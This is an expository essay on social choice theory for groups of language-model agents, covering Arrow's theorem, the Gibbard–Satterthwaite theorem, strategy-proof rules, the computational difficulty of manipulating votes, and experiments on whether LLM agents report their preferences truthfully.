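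Most voting rules give up independence, for good reasons. Where an agent ranks other plans can indicate how strongly it prefers A to B. An agent that ranks A first and B last probably cares more about the difference than one that ranks them next to each other, though it can fake this signal. Gerry Mackie objects that independence excludes plainly relevant information. It would have forbidden using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush in the American presidential election of 2000, even though Nader was on the ballot. But independence would save language-model agents work. A group whose voting rule satisfied it could compare two drafts by asking its members about only those two, and adding a tenth draft wouldn't reopen the earlier comparisons.

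### Numerical utilities and grades

Arrow's theorem assumes that agents report only rankings. Suppose each agent instead reports a number for each plan, such as the engineering hours it would save, and the group ranks the plans by their totals. The group's ranking is always transitive and respects unanimity, no agent dictates it, and the order of plans A and B depends only on the numbers for A and B.

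This works only if the numbers share a unit. Suppose plan A saves one company 10 hours more than plan B, while B saves two other companies 3 and 4 hours more than A. A wins 10 to 7. If the first company's agent reports its savings in eight-hour working days instead, its 10 becomes 1.25 and B wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. An operator can convert days to hours, but has no way to convert between agents' general measures of how much they value a plan.

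Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds if agents report numerical utilities that can't be compared across agents. Under independence, the group must order A and B using only the two numbers each agent assigns to them. If each agent's zero point and unit are arbitrary, rescaling can turn those two numbers into any other two in the same order, so the group can use only their order, which a ranking already provides.

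A designer could put all agents on one scale by setting each one's favourite plan to 1 and its worst to 0, but this breaks independence. An agent that values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0 gives B a score of 0.5. If it then discovers that C is worth −10 to it, B's score rises to 0.75, although its view of A and B hasn't changed. The scale also treats all agents as having the same amount at stake, which may be false.

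A single owner can solve the problem by writing the same unit, such as dollars or processor hours, into every agent's instructions. Nine companies could agree to use dollars, though a thousand dollars may matter more to the smallest company. They would also have to trust one another's reports. If the agent that gains 4 hours from B reports 400, B wins, and the other companies may have no way to check the figure. A ranking limits this kind of exaggeration, because an agent can't place a plan higher than first.

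Grading plans requires less than a common unit of measurement. Each agent grades every plan as good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks the plans by their median grades. With an odd number of agents, this method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. If the nine agents call their first choice good, their second acceptable and their third poor, B and C both have a median of acceptable, while A's median is poor. Late in life, Arrow accepted that grading creates possibilities his theorem doesn't cover.

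But the agents have to mean the same thing by each grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if their standards may differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Nine copies of one model with the same instructions may be more likely to share a standard than agents that nine companies built separately.

### Limits on what agents may prefer

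Arrow required a procedure to handle every profile because its designer might know nothing about the agents' preferences in advance. Designers of software agents often know something about those preferences, but this may not prevent majority cycles. Suppose three agents divide 100 hours of machine time and each wants as much as possible for itself. This excludes many rankings, but majority voting can still produce a cycle. The division (50, 50, 0) loses to (60, 0, 40), which loses to (0, 10, 90), which loses to (50, 50, 0).

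Gordienko and colleagues (2026) describe three restrictions on voters' rankings under which majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. The first is single-peakedness, with an odd number of voters. The second, also for an odd number of voters, is group separability, which means that in any set of three or more options, some of the options form a block that each voter ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest. The nine agents' original ballots meet this condition because each agent ranks A either above both other plans or below both. The third is near-agreement, which means that no two voters disagree about more than one pair of options.

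They tested these restrictions on the language models' exam results, with the metrics as voters, in 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one restriction held in all 57 subjects. When every metric measured accuracy, single-peakedness held in all subjects in 411 of 415 combinations. When the metrics included speed or answer length, it held in all subjects in only 1,015 of 3,071. Many of the combinations compared only three to five models, and larger sets of models met the restrictions less often. Only four of the 80 datasets in the separate classifier collection met any of the three restrictions.

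The restrictions are more useful to benchmark designers than to the nine companies. A designer can examine the scores and then decide whether a single ranking makes sense, but rival agents need to agree on a procedure before anyone sees the ballots. The agents could agree to use majority voting if the ballots pass the test and Borda's rule if they don't. That combined procedure would produce a ranking for every profile, so Arrow's theorem would apply and the procedure would sometimes violate independence.

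### Whether a best procedure exists

Arrow's theorem shows that no ranking procedure meets a particular list of conditions in every profile. It doesn't measure how good a procedure is or show how often one will violate a condition. A procedure can violate one of Arrow's conditions and still be the best by some reasonable standard, so *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* is wrong to infer from the theorem that "an optimal decision-making process does not exist".

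Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, in that case, with an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support.

With more options, the best procedure depends on its purpose. In most of the debates that the review covers, the agents are looking for a correct answer, so it is natural to judge a procedure by its chance of finding one. Grossi shows that the best rule then depends on what is assumed about the agents' errors. If each agent judges every pair correctly with the same probability above one half, independently of all other judgments, Kemeny's rule finds the ranking most likely to be correct. Borda's rule finds the most likely correct winner if agents err independently and, with three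 options, each agent ranks the correct one first, second or third with probabilities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Each additional Borda point then doubles an option's likelihood. If the nine agents were trying to identify the safest plan under these assumptions, with no prior reason to favour any plan, B's lead of 11 points to 8 and 8 would give it an 80% chance of being the safest.

Language models' errors may fit neither set of assumptions, but developers can measure accuracy directly, as the review recommends. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that requiring consensus worked better on knowledge tasks, while voting worked better on reasoning tasks. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, and voting with models of about 8 billion. When the nine companies' interests conflict, they have no correct answer to test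 against. They have to agree on a standard for judging the rules before they can look for the best one, and they may disagree about the standard as much as about the plans.

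## Misreporting preferences and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem limits what a group can do with honest ballots. But an agent's true ranking is private, and the agent can sometimes get a better result by reporting a false one. Social choice theorists call this manipulation, or strategic voting. A rule is strategy-proof if no single agent can gain by misreporting its ranking. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use "manipulation" only as a technical term, since people may disagree about whether strategic voting is wrong.

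### Manipulating the nine-agent vote

On the original ballots, four agents rank the plans A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. Ties go to C first, then B, then A. In each case below, one agent lies and the other eight vote honestly.

Under plurality, the patch (A) wins with 4 votes to 3 for the new module (C) and 2 for the reorganisation (B). An agent that ranks the plans B, C, A can vote for C instead of B. A and C then tie at 4, and C wins under the fixed tie-breaking order, so the agent gets its second choice instead of its last.

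Instant runoff eliminates B first and elects C. If one of A's four supporters reports B, A, C, each plan is ranked first on three ballots, and the fixed order breaks the tie by eliminating A. The three remaining A, B, C ballots then count for B, which beats C by 6 to 3. The agent has helped eliminate its favourite but gets its second choice instead of its last.

Under Copeland's rule, B wins because it beats both other plans. Suppose one agent whose true ranking is C, B, A reports C, A, B. A now beats B by 5 to 4, while B still beats C by 6 to 3 and C still beats A by 5 to 4. Each plan has one win, so the tie-breaking order elects C, the agent's favourite. The logged ballots form a majority cycle that doesn't exist in the agents' true preferences, and nobody could tell this from the ballots.

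No single agent can gain by misreporting its preferences under Borda's rule, which gives B 11 points and the other plans 8 each. An agent that prefers another plan to B already gives that plan the maximum of two points. It can take one point from B by ranking it last, but B still wins with 10 points because no other plan has more than 9. B's two supporters have nothing to gain because B already wins.

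Agents can still manipulate Borda's rule in other profiles. If one of B's two supporters truly preferred C, B, A, the honest scores would be 10 for B, 9 for C and 8 for A. If one of the four agents with that ranking reported C, A, B instead, all three plans would have 9 points and C would win the tie.

An agent can find these lies only if it has a good idea of how the others will vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that voters have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know the other ballots or the rule, but that a designer often can't guarantee that they won't know. The nine companies know one another's business, and their agents can read the log of earlier votes.

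### The theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that strategic voting is unavoidable. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules for a finite number of agents. The rule must accept any ranking from each agent and return exactly one option for each profile of rankings, without using chance. At least three options must each win in some profile. Any such rule that is strategy-proof has a dictator, a fixed agent that always gets the option it ranks highest among those that can win.

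Changing the form of the ballot doesn't help. Gibbard proved more generally that if agents choose actions and those actions determine the outcome, no nontrivial procedure can guarantee every agent an action that is best whatever the others do. Under approval voting, for example, an agent that ranks the plans B, C, A should approve C if the contest is between A and C, but not if it is between B and C.

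### Why it is true

If A wins under a strategy-proof rule and one agent then changes its ballot without moving any option from below A to above A, A must still win. The proof begins with this fact, which Demuynck (2026) derives for two agents in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*. Suppose the winner changed to B instead. If the agent ranked B above A on its old ballot, an agent with those preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot. If it ranked A above B, it still does on the new ballot, so an agent whose preferences match the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one.

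It follows that an option that can win at all must win when every agent ranks it first. If we take any profile in which it wins and raise it to the top of each ballot in turn, it keeps winning. Similarly, if A can win and every agent ranks A above B, then B can't win. If B did win, it would still win after A moved to the top of every ballot, because no option would have risen past B. But every agent would then rank A first, so A would have to win.

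With two agents, these facts rule out compromise. Suppose agent 1 ranks the plans A, C, B and agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and suppose a strategy-proof rule picks C, the second choice of both.

| Agent 1's ballot | Agent 2's ballot | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | B, C, A | C (assumed) |
| A, B, C | B, C, A | B |
| A, C, B | B, A, C | A |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | both A and B |

Suppose the rule picks C when agent 1 reports A, C, B and agent 2 reports B, C, A. If agent 1 switches to A, B, C, both agents rank B above C, so C can't win. A can't win either, or agent 1 would have gained by lying, so B must win. By the same reasoning, A must win if only agent 2 switches, to B, A, C. Now suppose both switch. Compared with the case where only agent 1 switched, agent 2 has only reordered the plans below B, so B must still win. Compared with the case where only agent 2 switched, agent 1 has only reordered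 the plans below A, so A must still win. The rule can't pick both, so it can't have picked C in the original case.

A strategy-proof rule for two agents must therefore always pick the favourite of one agent or the other. Demuynck, following a proof by Arunava Sen, shows that the rule must pick the same agent's favourite every time, and extends the result to larger groups.

Arrow's theorem can also complete the proof for any number of agents. This version compares A with B by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each agent's order of the two, and checking which one the rule picks. The rule can't pick a third option, because every agent now ranks A above it. Repeating this for every pair gives a group ranking. The ranking satisfies the Pareto condition because an option that everyone ranks first must win, and it satisfies independence because reordering the options below A and B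 can't change the winner.

The ranking also has no cycles. Suppose it had one among plans A, B and C. Move all three to the top of every ballot, and suppose the rule picks A. Moving B to third place raises nothing past A, so A still wins and therefore ranks above C. Moving C to third place instead shows that A ranks above B. So A ranks above both B and C, which is impossible because every plan in a cycle ranks below one of the others.

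By Arrow's theorem, the group ranking has a dictator. This agent must also be a dictator under the voting rule. If the rule picked B when the dictator ranked A first, moving A and B to the top of every ballot would leave B as the winner. The group ranking would then put B above A, which is impossible because the dictator ranks A above B.

The previous section gave good reasons for dropping independence, but this proof shows that dropping it leaves a rule open to manipulation, because every strategy-proof rule produces a ranking that satisfies independence. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, writes out the derivation from Arrow's theorem in a form a computer can check and discusses gaps in published proofs. Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, proves the theorem directly, using the same two steps as the earlier proof by decisive groups.

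### Voting on two options

Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, because a false ballot can only help the option the agent likes less. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that majority rule is the only voting rule that is strategy-proof and decisive, respects unanimity, satisfies independence, and treats all voters and all options alike. With three or more options, majority rule can have all these properties only if the agents' possible preferences exclude majority cycles.

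The nine companies have three plans, so somebody would have to remove one, and that choice would again influence the result. The agents could vote on which plan to remove, but the two votes together would form one procedure with three possible winners, so the theorem would apply to it.

### The median rule

The median rule works for single-peaked preferences, such as those on the nine agents' original ballots. Each agent names its favourite option, and the group lines up the nine favourites in order from A to C and adopts the middle one. Here the middle one is the fifth in line, which is B.

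No agent can gain by lying. If one of A's supporters names B or C, the fifth favourite is still B. If one of C's supporters names B, the result stays the same, and if it names A, the result moves to A, that agent's last choice. Brandt and colleagues note that even a group of agents can't gain by lying together. The rule also doesn't have to pick the middle favourite. If the companies wanted major changes to require wider support, they could always adopt the third favourite from the left, which here is A, and the rule would still be strategy-proof.

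The agents need to report only their favourites, not rank every option. But the guarantee requires single-peaked preferences. Suppose the three companies that favour the new module (C) would rather patch the code (A) than reorganise it (B), as in the section on cycles. The median rule still elects B, their last choice. If the agent for one of these companies names A instead of C, A gets five votes and wins, so the agent gains by lying.

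Brandt and colleagues also describe a more general result by Hervé Moulin. If the possible preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, a rule that picks that winner is strategy-proof. The false ballot under Copeland's rule worked only because the ranking C, A, B doesn't fit the same line as the true preferences.

If a plan consists of several quantities, the group can take the median of each. Of the three agents that set machine time earlier, one wanted no change, one wanted 10 more hours of tests, and one wanted 10 more hours of scans. The median is no change for either tests or scans, and no agent can gain by lying if its preferred hours of tests don't depend on the hours of scans. But Border and Jordan proved, for a standard class of preferences, that if even slight dependence is possible, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is dictatorial.

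### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers rules that give each option a probability. He calls such a rule strategy-proof if an agent can't raise its expected utility by misreporting its ranking, whatever utilities that ranking reflects. One example is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. An agent's ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins, so the agent can't gain by naming anything but its true favorite. Under this rule, the nine agents would get A with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with 2/9.

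Another strategy-proof method draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Here B would win two times in three, C once in three, and A never. This is a better lottery for most of the agents, but the method can select one option even when every agent prefers another. If all nine agents ranked the plans B, C, A, the draw would still exclude B one time in three, and C would win.

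Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules that each depend on only one voter's ballot or allow only two fixed options to win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never pick one when everybody prefers another, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, in which agents may have equal or unequal chances of being the dictator. Maximal lotteries are not random dictatorships, so agents can manipulate them. On the original ballots, an agent that prefers C to B and B to A can report C, A, B instead, which changes the lottery from a certain win for B to 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. The agent gains if it values C at 1, A at 0 and B at less than 0.25.

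Random dictatorship can also miss a compromise that everyone prefers. Suppose every company values its first choice at 1, its second at 0.9 and its last at 0. No company expects more than 0.65 from the draw, but B is worth at least 0.9 to each, so all nine would rather have B for certain. Gibbard showed that any strategy-proof rule without a single fixed dictator will sometimes choose a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one. He considered such mixtures "grossly defective" for community decisions. Random dictatorship is easier to accept for small, frequent decisions, because over many draws each company gets its way in proportion to its chance of being picked.

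### Returning several winners

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a voting rule that always returns a single winner. Endriss (2023) objects in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that no natural voting rule does this without a tie-breaking rule. To study rules that return a set of winners, theorists need to specify how an agent compares two sets. For example, an optimistic agent judges a set by its best member, and a pessimistic agent judges it by its worst.

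Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, extended the theorem to such rules without assuming that agents agree on how the group will break ties. If there are at least three options and each can be the only winner, an optimist or a pessimist can manipulate the rule in some profile, unless one agent's favourite is always among the winners. Under plurality without tie-breaking, for example, the agent that ranks the options B, C, A can vote for C and change the result from A alone to a tie between A and C. An optimist counts this as a gain, while a pessimist sees no difference.

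Neither type can manipulate a rule that returns every agent's favourite. But for the nine agents it returns all three plans, so it eliminates none of them. Other rules are strategy-proof under weaker assumptions about how agents compare sets. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a group that needs one plan must still choose from the set. If it uses a fixed order, the original theorem applies to the whole procedure, and if it draws lots, Gibbard's 1977 theorem applies.

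### How often agents can manipulate, and whether it does harm

The theorem shows only that some profile allows manipulation. Under plurality with the fixed tie-breaking order used here, if all rankings of three plans are equally likely, a single agent can gain by misreporting in 1 in 6 profiles of three agents and about 28% of profiles of nine. The share is close to zero in a very large electorate because one ballot rarely changes the result, so small groups of agents are more exposed to manipulation than national elections.

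Brandt and colleagues report a general 2010 result by Isaksson and others for rules that treat all options alike and aren't close to a dictatorship. If rankings are again random, the chance that a random agent gains by submitting a random ballot falls no faster than polynomially as the numbers of agents and options grow. This lower bound allows the chance to be small, but it means that a computer can find manipulable profiles by repeated sampling. The next section covers the harder task of finding a profitable lie in a given profile.

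Manipulation doesn't always hurt the group. The lie under plurality replaced A with C, which five of the nine agents prefer, and the lie under instant runoff replaced C with B, which six prefer. The lie under Copeland's rule replaced B with C, though six agents prefer B. Conitzer and Walsh cite an argument by Dowding and van Hees that supporters of democracy needn't worry about manipulation, and the first two cases fit it.

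Conitzer and Walsh are still concerned about what happens when many voters manipulate. All the agents may desert a popular plan because each expects the others to desert it. Agents can also miscoordinate. If C's three supporters vote for B under plurality while B's two supporters vote for C, A still wins by 4 votes to 3 and 2, even though all five compromised. The ballots no longer record what the companies wanted, which makes it harder to draft better plans next time. Companies that can predict the other ballots gain an advantage over those that can't, and all of them use computation to make predictions when they could have used it to work on the login code.

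### Agents built to report honestly

The theorem describes incentives to misreport preferences, but an agent need not act on them. If developers could build agents that always reported their true rankings, those agents could use Borda's or Copeland's rule without worrying about lies.

Current language models often report their preferences truthfully, but this depends on the procedure. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents submit rankings to procedures that match, for example, five students with five schools. Every agent knew all the others' preferences. Under deferred acceptance, in which students can't gain by lying, agents reported truthfully 95% of the time in two of the preference settings, compared with about 55% of people in a similar experiment. Under random serial dictatorship, in which agents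 choose in random order from what remains, the rate was 99% to 100%. But many agents misreported under the Boston procedure, which fills places by first choices and so penalises an agent that ranks a popular school first and doesn't get in. The agents were most truthful when lying couldn't help them, so these results give little reason to expect truthful votes under a manipulable voting rule.

A strategy-proof procedure doesn't guarantee honest reports either. Gemini agents were often truthful only 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, another procedure in which lying can't help. In an auction where bidding one's true value is always best, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that one small Llama model's winning bid equaled its true value in 30 of 30 trials, while another's did in only 1 of 30. The second model underbid by less than one unit on average, so it probably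 made mistakes rather than following a strategy. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to test manipulation in elections directly by comparing instructions to vote sincerely with instructions to get the best possible winner, but they have published only the design and baselines.

Even if agents are honest, owners with different preferences can misreport them through the agents' instructions. A company that favours C can instruct its agent to rank the options C, A, B. The agent reports this ranking truthfully, and the company still creates the false cycle under Copeland's rule. The theorem applies to the companies because their instructions serve as the ballots in the same voting rule.

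*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses this incentive for agents that learn through repeated play. In one example, two firms use agents to decide how much to produce. If both firms tell their agents their true unit cost of 1/2, each earns 1/36. If only one claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the dishonest firm earns 1/32. But when both firms lie in their own interest, each claims a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50. Each agent serves its firm faithfully according to the cost it was given. The paper also reports that owners can gain by lying to learning agents in a repeated auction where bidding truthfully would otherwise be best. A single vote gives agents no chance to adapt to one another, so if the voting rule is strategy-proof and the agents are honest, owners have no reason to lie.

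Honest agents can still be useful under a manipulable rule. An owner who wants to lie must work out the false ranking without the agent's help. If the agent derives its ranking from the company's code, budget and launch dates, the owner would also have to falsify those records. The companies could agree to use the same audited model and keep a log of its instructions. The case for honest agents is stronger when one company owns all nine, because the owner gains nothing by deceiving its own group.

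Between rivals, however, a company may lose out if it is the only one to adopt an honest agent. After the false ballot under Copeland's rule, A's four supporters get C, their last choice. One of them could make B win again by reporting B, A, C, but an honest agent wouldn't. Audits may also miss subtle distortions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that the same model can report incompatible rankings when its role or the framing of the decision changes. The owner's instructions are supposed to determine which ranking is true, but an owner could change the ballot without writing anything false, by stressing next week's launch over years of maintenance. Unless the nine companies can check both the instructions and the priorities behind them, they should assume that some ballots will be strategic when they choose a voting rule.

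## How hard it is for an agent to find a profitable lie

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves that profitable lies exist, but an agent still has to find one. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a group could protect a vote by choosing a rule under which the winner is quick to compute but a profitable false ballot takes impractically long to work out. They compared this to cryptography, where the intended reader can decipher a message easily and an eavesdropper can't. They assumed that the liar knows every other ballot, so that the protection would not depend on keeping ballots secret.

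This protection is weaker against software agents than against human voters. Few people would run a long calculation before voting in a committee, but once an expert has written a program to find profitable lies, any number of agents can copy it.

### A greedy search for a false ballot

Bartholdi and colleagues first showed that a simple procedure finds a profitable lie under many common rules. The agent picks a target that it prefers to the option that would win if it voted honestly, and ranks that target first. For second place, it tries the remaining options one at a time and keeps the first that can be ranked there without beating the target. It fills the lower places in the same way. If no remaining option fits, no ballot can make the target win, and the agent can try another target.

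On the nine agents' original ballots, the reorganisation (B) wins under Copeland's rule. Suppose one of the three agents that rank the plans C, B, A wants the new module (C) to win, and the other eight vote honestly:

| Place | Plan tried | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C beats A, 5 to 4, and loses to B | keep (target) |
| 2 | B | B beats both A and C, so B wins | reject |
| 2 | A | A, B and C each win one contest, and C wins the tie | keep |
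| 3 | B | nothing changes | keep |

The agent ends up with the ballot C, A, B, the same lie that created a false majority cycle in the previous section.

If some ballot would make the target win, the procedure always finds one, provided that the rule meets two conditions. The rule must give each option a score and elect the highest, and ranking an option above more of the others must never lower its score. Suppose the procedure gets stuck even though a winning ballot exists. Take the unplaced option that the winning ballot ranks highest. That ballot ranks it above all the other unplaced options, and the target still beats it. If the agent put this option in the next free place, it would rank above only those other unplaced options, so its score would be no higher than on the winning ballot. The target's score would be no lower than on the winning ballot, because the target is already at the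 top. The target would therefore still beat this option, so the agent could have placed it and the procedure wasn't stuck.

Plurality, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and minimax all meet the conditions. Any weighted sum of their scores does too, so a designer can't stop the search by blending several of these rules. With ten options, the agent needs at most 45 checks for each target, although there are 3.6 million possible ballots. With twenty options, it needs at most 190.

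### Rules that defeat the greedy search

Bartholdi and colleagues then found that the procedure doesn't work for second-order Copeland, which breaks ties under Copeland's rule by adding up the scores of the options that each tied option has beaten. Chess federations use the same method, or a close variant, to separate players with equal scores. An agent that ranks one option above another may raise the first option's score, which also helps every rival that has beaten it, so the agent can't judge each place on its ballot separately.

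They proved that finding a winning ballot under this rule is NP-hard by turning a logic puzzle into an election. Suppose the other ballots leave many pairs of options tied, so that the agent's ballot decides each pair. The target is slightly ahead of a group of rivals. Each rival catches up only if three particular options, from three different pairs, all win, so the agent must decide the pairs so that at least one of each rival's three options loses. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. Each pair stands for a true-or-false statement, and each rival stands for a condition that the statements must meet. With fifty pairs, the agent has about 10¹⁵ combinations to choose from.

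Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulation is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which is the same as instant runoff when there is one winner. Instant runoff defeats the greedy search because putting the target first can be a mistake. Suppose seven agents vote, with the usual order for ties (C, then B, then A):

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
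|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Plans A and B tie for last place with two votes each, and the fixed order removes A. A's two ballots go to B, which beats C by 4 to 3. If one of C's three supporters reports A, C, B instead, A has three votes and B and C have two each. The fixed order now removes B, whose ballots go to C, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The agent gets its favourite by ranking it second, and no ballot with C at the top would have worked. In a contest with more rounds, the agent has to consider how each possible order of eliminations would affect the next round.

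### Why worst-case hardness protects little

A proof of NP-hardness shows only that some cases are hard, and only when the number of options can grow without limit. *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) notes that the hardness result for the single transferable vote depends on this unlimited growth. With three options, an agent has only five false ballots to try under any rule that takes rankings. With ten options, a program that can count a million elections a second can try every ballot in about four seconds. With twenty, it would need about 77,000 years, so exhaustive search becomes impractical somewhere between ten and twenty options.

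Even with a long list, the agent may face an election in which a profitable lie isn't hard to find. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and said they would have preferred a rule that is dependably hard to abuse. They also conceded that a good shortcut for finding such lies in typical elections would weaken their proposal. They replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it doesn't establish how many elections an agent can manipulate either. The reply is fair as a point of theory, but it doesn't help a group that wants protection in most of its votes.

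Hardness looked more promising as a defence against coalitions, because it can appear with only three options when some agents have more votes than others. Suppose five colluding agents have 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 votes. They want C to win under Borda's rule, so they all rank it first. Each must also rank either A or B second, which gives that option one point per vote. If A and B can each receive at most 6 more points without matching C's score, the two agents with 3 votes must rank one of them second, and the three agents with 2 votes must rank the other second. In general, the coalition has to divide a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard.

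Procaccia and Rosenschein tested a greedy method for coalitions. Each colluder in turn ranks the target first and the other options from lowest to highest current score, so the strongest rival gets the fewest points. In one example, rivals A and B start level, and the target wins only if neither gains more than 6 points. The colluders give 3 points to A, 3 to B, 2 to A, 2 to B and 2 to A. A gains 7 points, so the method fails, but it would have succeeded if the limit had been 7. The method fails only when the coalition must balance its votes almost perfectly, which is rare.

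For Borda's rule and similar scoring rules with a fixed number of options, they proved that the method's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the coalition grows. The proof covers elections drawn at random from a distribution they designed to contain many hard cases. They admit that this choice may be controversial, because nobody has proved that success on this distribution carries over to other natural ones. They did prove a similar result for uniformly random scores, except when the coalition's size is close to the square root of the number of honest voters.

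The square root of the number of voters matters because random votes typically leave a gap of about that size between two evenly matched options. If 10,000 honest agents vote at random, the gap is around 100 points, which ten colluders can rarely close but a thousand nearly always can. *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, by Procaccia and Rosenschein, studies scoring rules with a fixed number of options and honest voters who choose their ballots independently. As the electorate grows, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never affects the result. If two or more options share the highest expected score, a coalition much larger than the square root, but still a small fraction of the electorate, can almost always choose the winner from among them. If one option has a higher expected score than the rest,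 a coalition of that size almost never changes the result.

An agent can therefore usually work out whether a coalition has a chance from its size and the expected scores, without a difficult search. The result also suggests that large groups of independent voters have some protection against a few liars. A group of nine agents has much less, because one or two colluders are not negligible compared with three, the square root of nine.

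### Lies found by chance

An agent may not need a method for finding a profitable lie if random changes to its ballot work often enough. Several quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem give a minimum for how often such changes work, assuming that every ranking is equally likely. They use ε (epsilon) for a rule's distance from being strategy-proof, which is the share of profiles whose winner would have to change to make the rule strategy-proof.

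*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that, with three options, a random false ballot from a random voter has a non-negligible chance of benefiting that voter, unless the voting rule is close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners. An agent with three options can try all six rankings, so the result doesn't address computational difficulty.

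The polynomial bound in the previous section comes from *The Geometry of Manipulation* by Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), which covers four or more options, where the search can be long. They also proved that some of the profitable lies rearrange only four neighbouring options on the honest ballot. With ten options, a ballot has seven such blocks and each block has 24 orders, so an agent has at most 161 changed ballots to test instead of 3.6 million. For n voters and q options, such a lie works in at least ε²/(10⁴n³q³⁰) of profiles. This bound must fall somewhat as voters are added, as plurality shows.

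Their proof applies only to rules that treat all options alike, which excludes the nine agents' rules because their tie-breaking order favours C. The agents could not simply switch to a rule that treats options equally, because with nine voters and three options, no single-winner rule treats all voters and all options alike. This follows from a theorem that Mossel and Rácz (2011) cite in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. Suppose three agents report the ranking A, B, C, three report B, C, A, and three report C, A, B. The three plans are then in identical positions, and the rule has no impartial way to choose one. Mossel and Rácz extended the quantitative theorem to rules that favour some options, including rules that forbid certain outcomes, as a search engine does in child-safe mode.

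Mossel and Rácz's guaranteed minimum share is ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶), where k is the number of options. For nine agents and three plans, that is less than 1 in 10¹⁸². The true share under plurality is about 28%, as the previous section reported, so the formula is useless as an estimate. They wanted to prove that the share falls no faster than polynomially as voters and options are added, and didn't try to make the bound tight. Their result means that under any rule of this kind, some profitable lies can be found without an exponential search.

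The theorems do not rule out some protection, because they show only that profitable lies are easy to find in a certain share of random profiles. A particular agent in a particular vote may still face a hard case. Real ballots are also not uniformly random, and a single lie is less likely to change the result when most agents agree.

### Learning to lie with limited information

The results so far mostly concern agents that know how everyone else will vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, studied what an agent could do with less information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. In each election, one network voted and all the other voters were honest.

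Each network received its own utilities for the options and one of six kinds of information about the election: the number of first-place votes for each option, the order of the options by first-place votes, the winner of each pairwise contest, the margins of those contests, the order of those margins by size, or only the option that would win if everyone voted honestly. The network then chose a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured its average gain over an honest ballot, as a share of the difference in utility between its best and worst options. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator with access to every ballot, which always submitted the most profitable ranking.

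The eight rules tested were plurality, Borda's rule, instant runoff, minimax and four less common rules that, like minimax, always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Borda's rule was highly manipulable even when the network knew only who won each pairwise contest, and fairly small networks learned to exploit it. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda's rule, shared some of this weakness. Instant runoff was much more resistant under limited information, although the ideal manipulator could exploit it quite profitably.

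But how well instant runoff resists manipulation depends on what the agent knows. Under instant runoff, networks that knew only which option would win if everyone voted honestly got 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. With the same information, networks gained almost nothing or lost when they tried to manipulate minimax or Split Cycle, a rule that ignores the weakest majority in every cycle and elects the options left unbeaten. These two rules were the least manipulable overall. When voters preferred options close to their own position on a plane, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating either rule. The nine companies' agents can probably guess the likely winner from earlier votes, so instant runoff would protect them less than its reputation suggests.

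These are averages over many random elections, and the opposite can be true in a single election. On the nine agents' original ballots, one false ballot can change the winner under instant runoff but not under Borda's rule.

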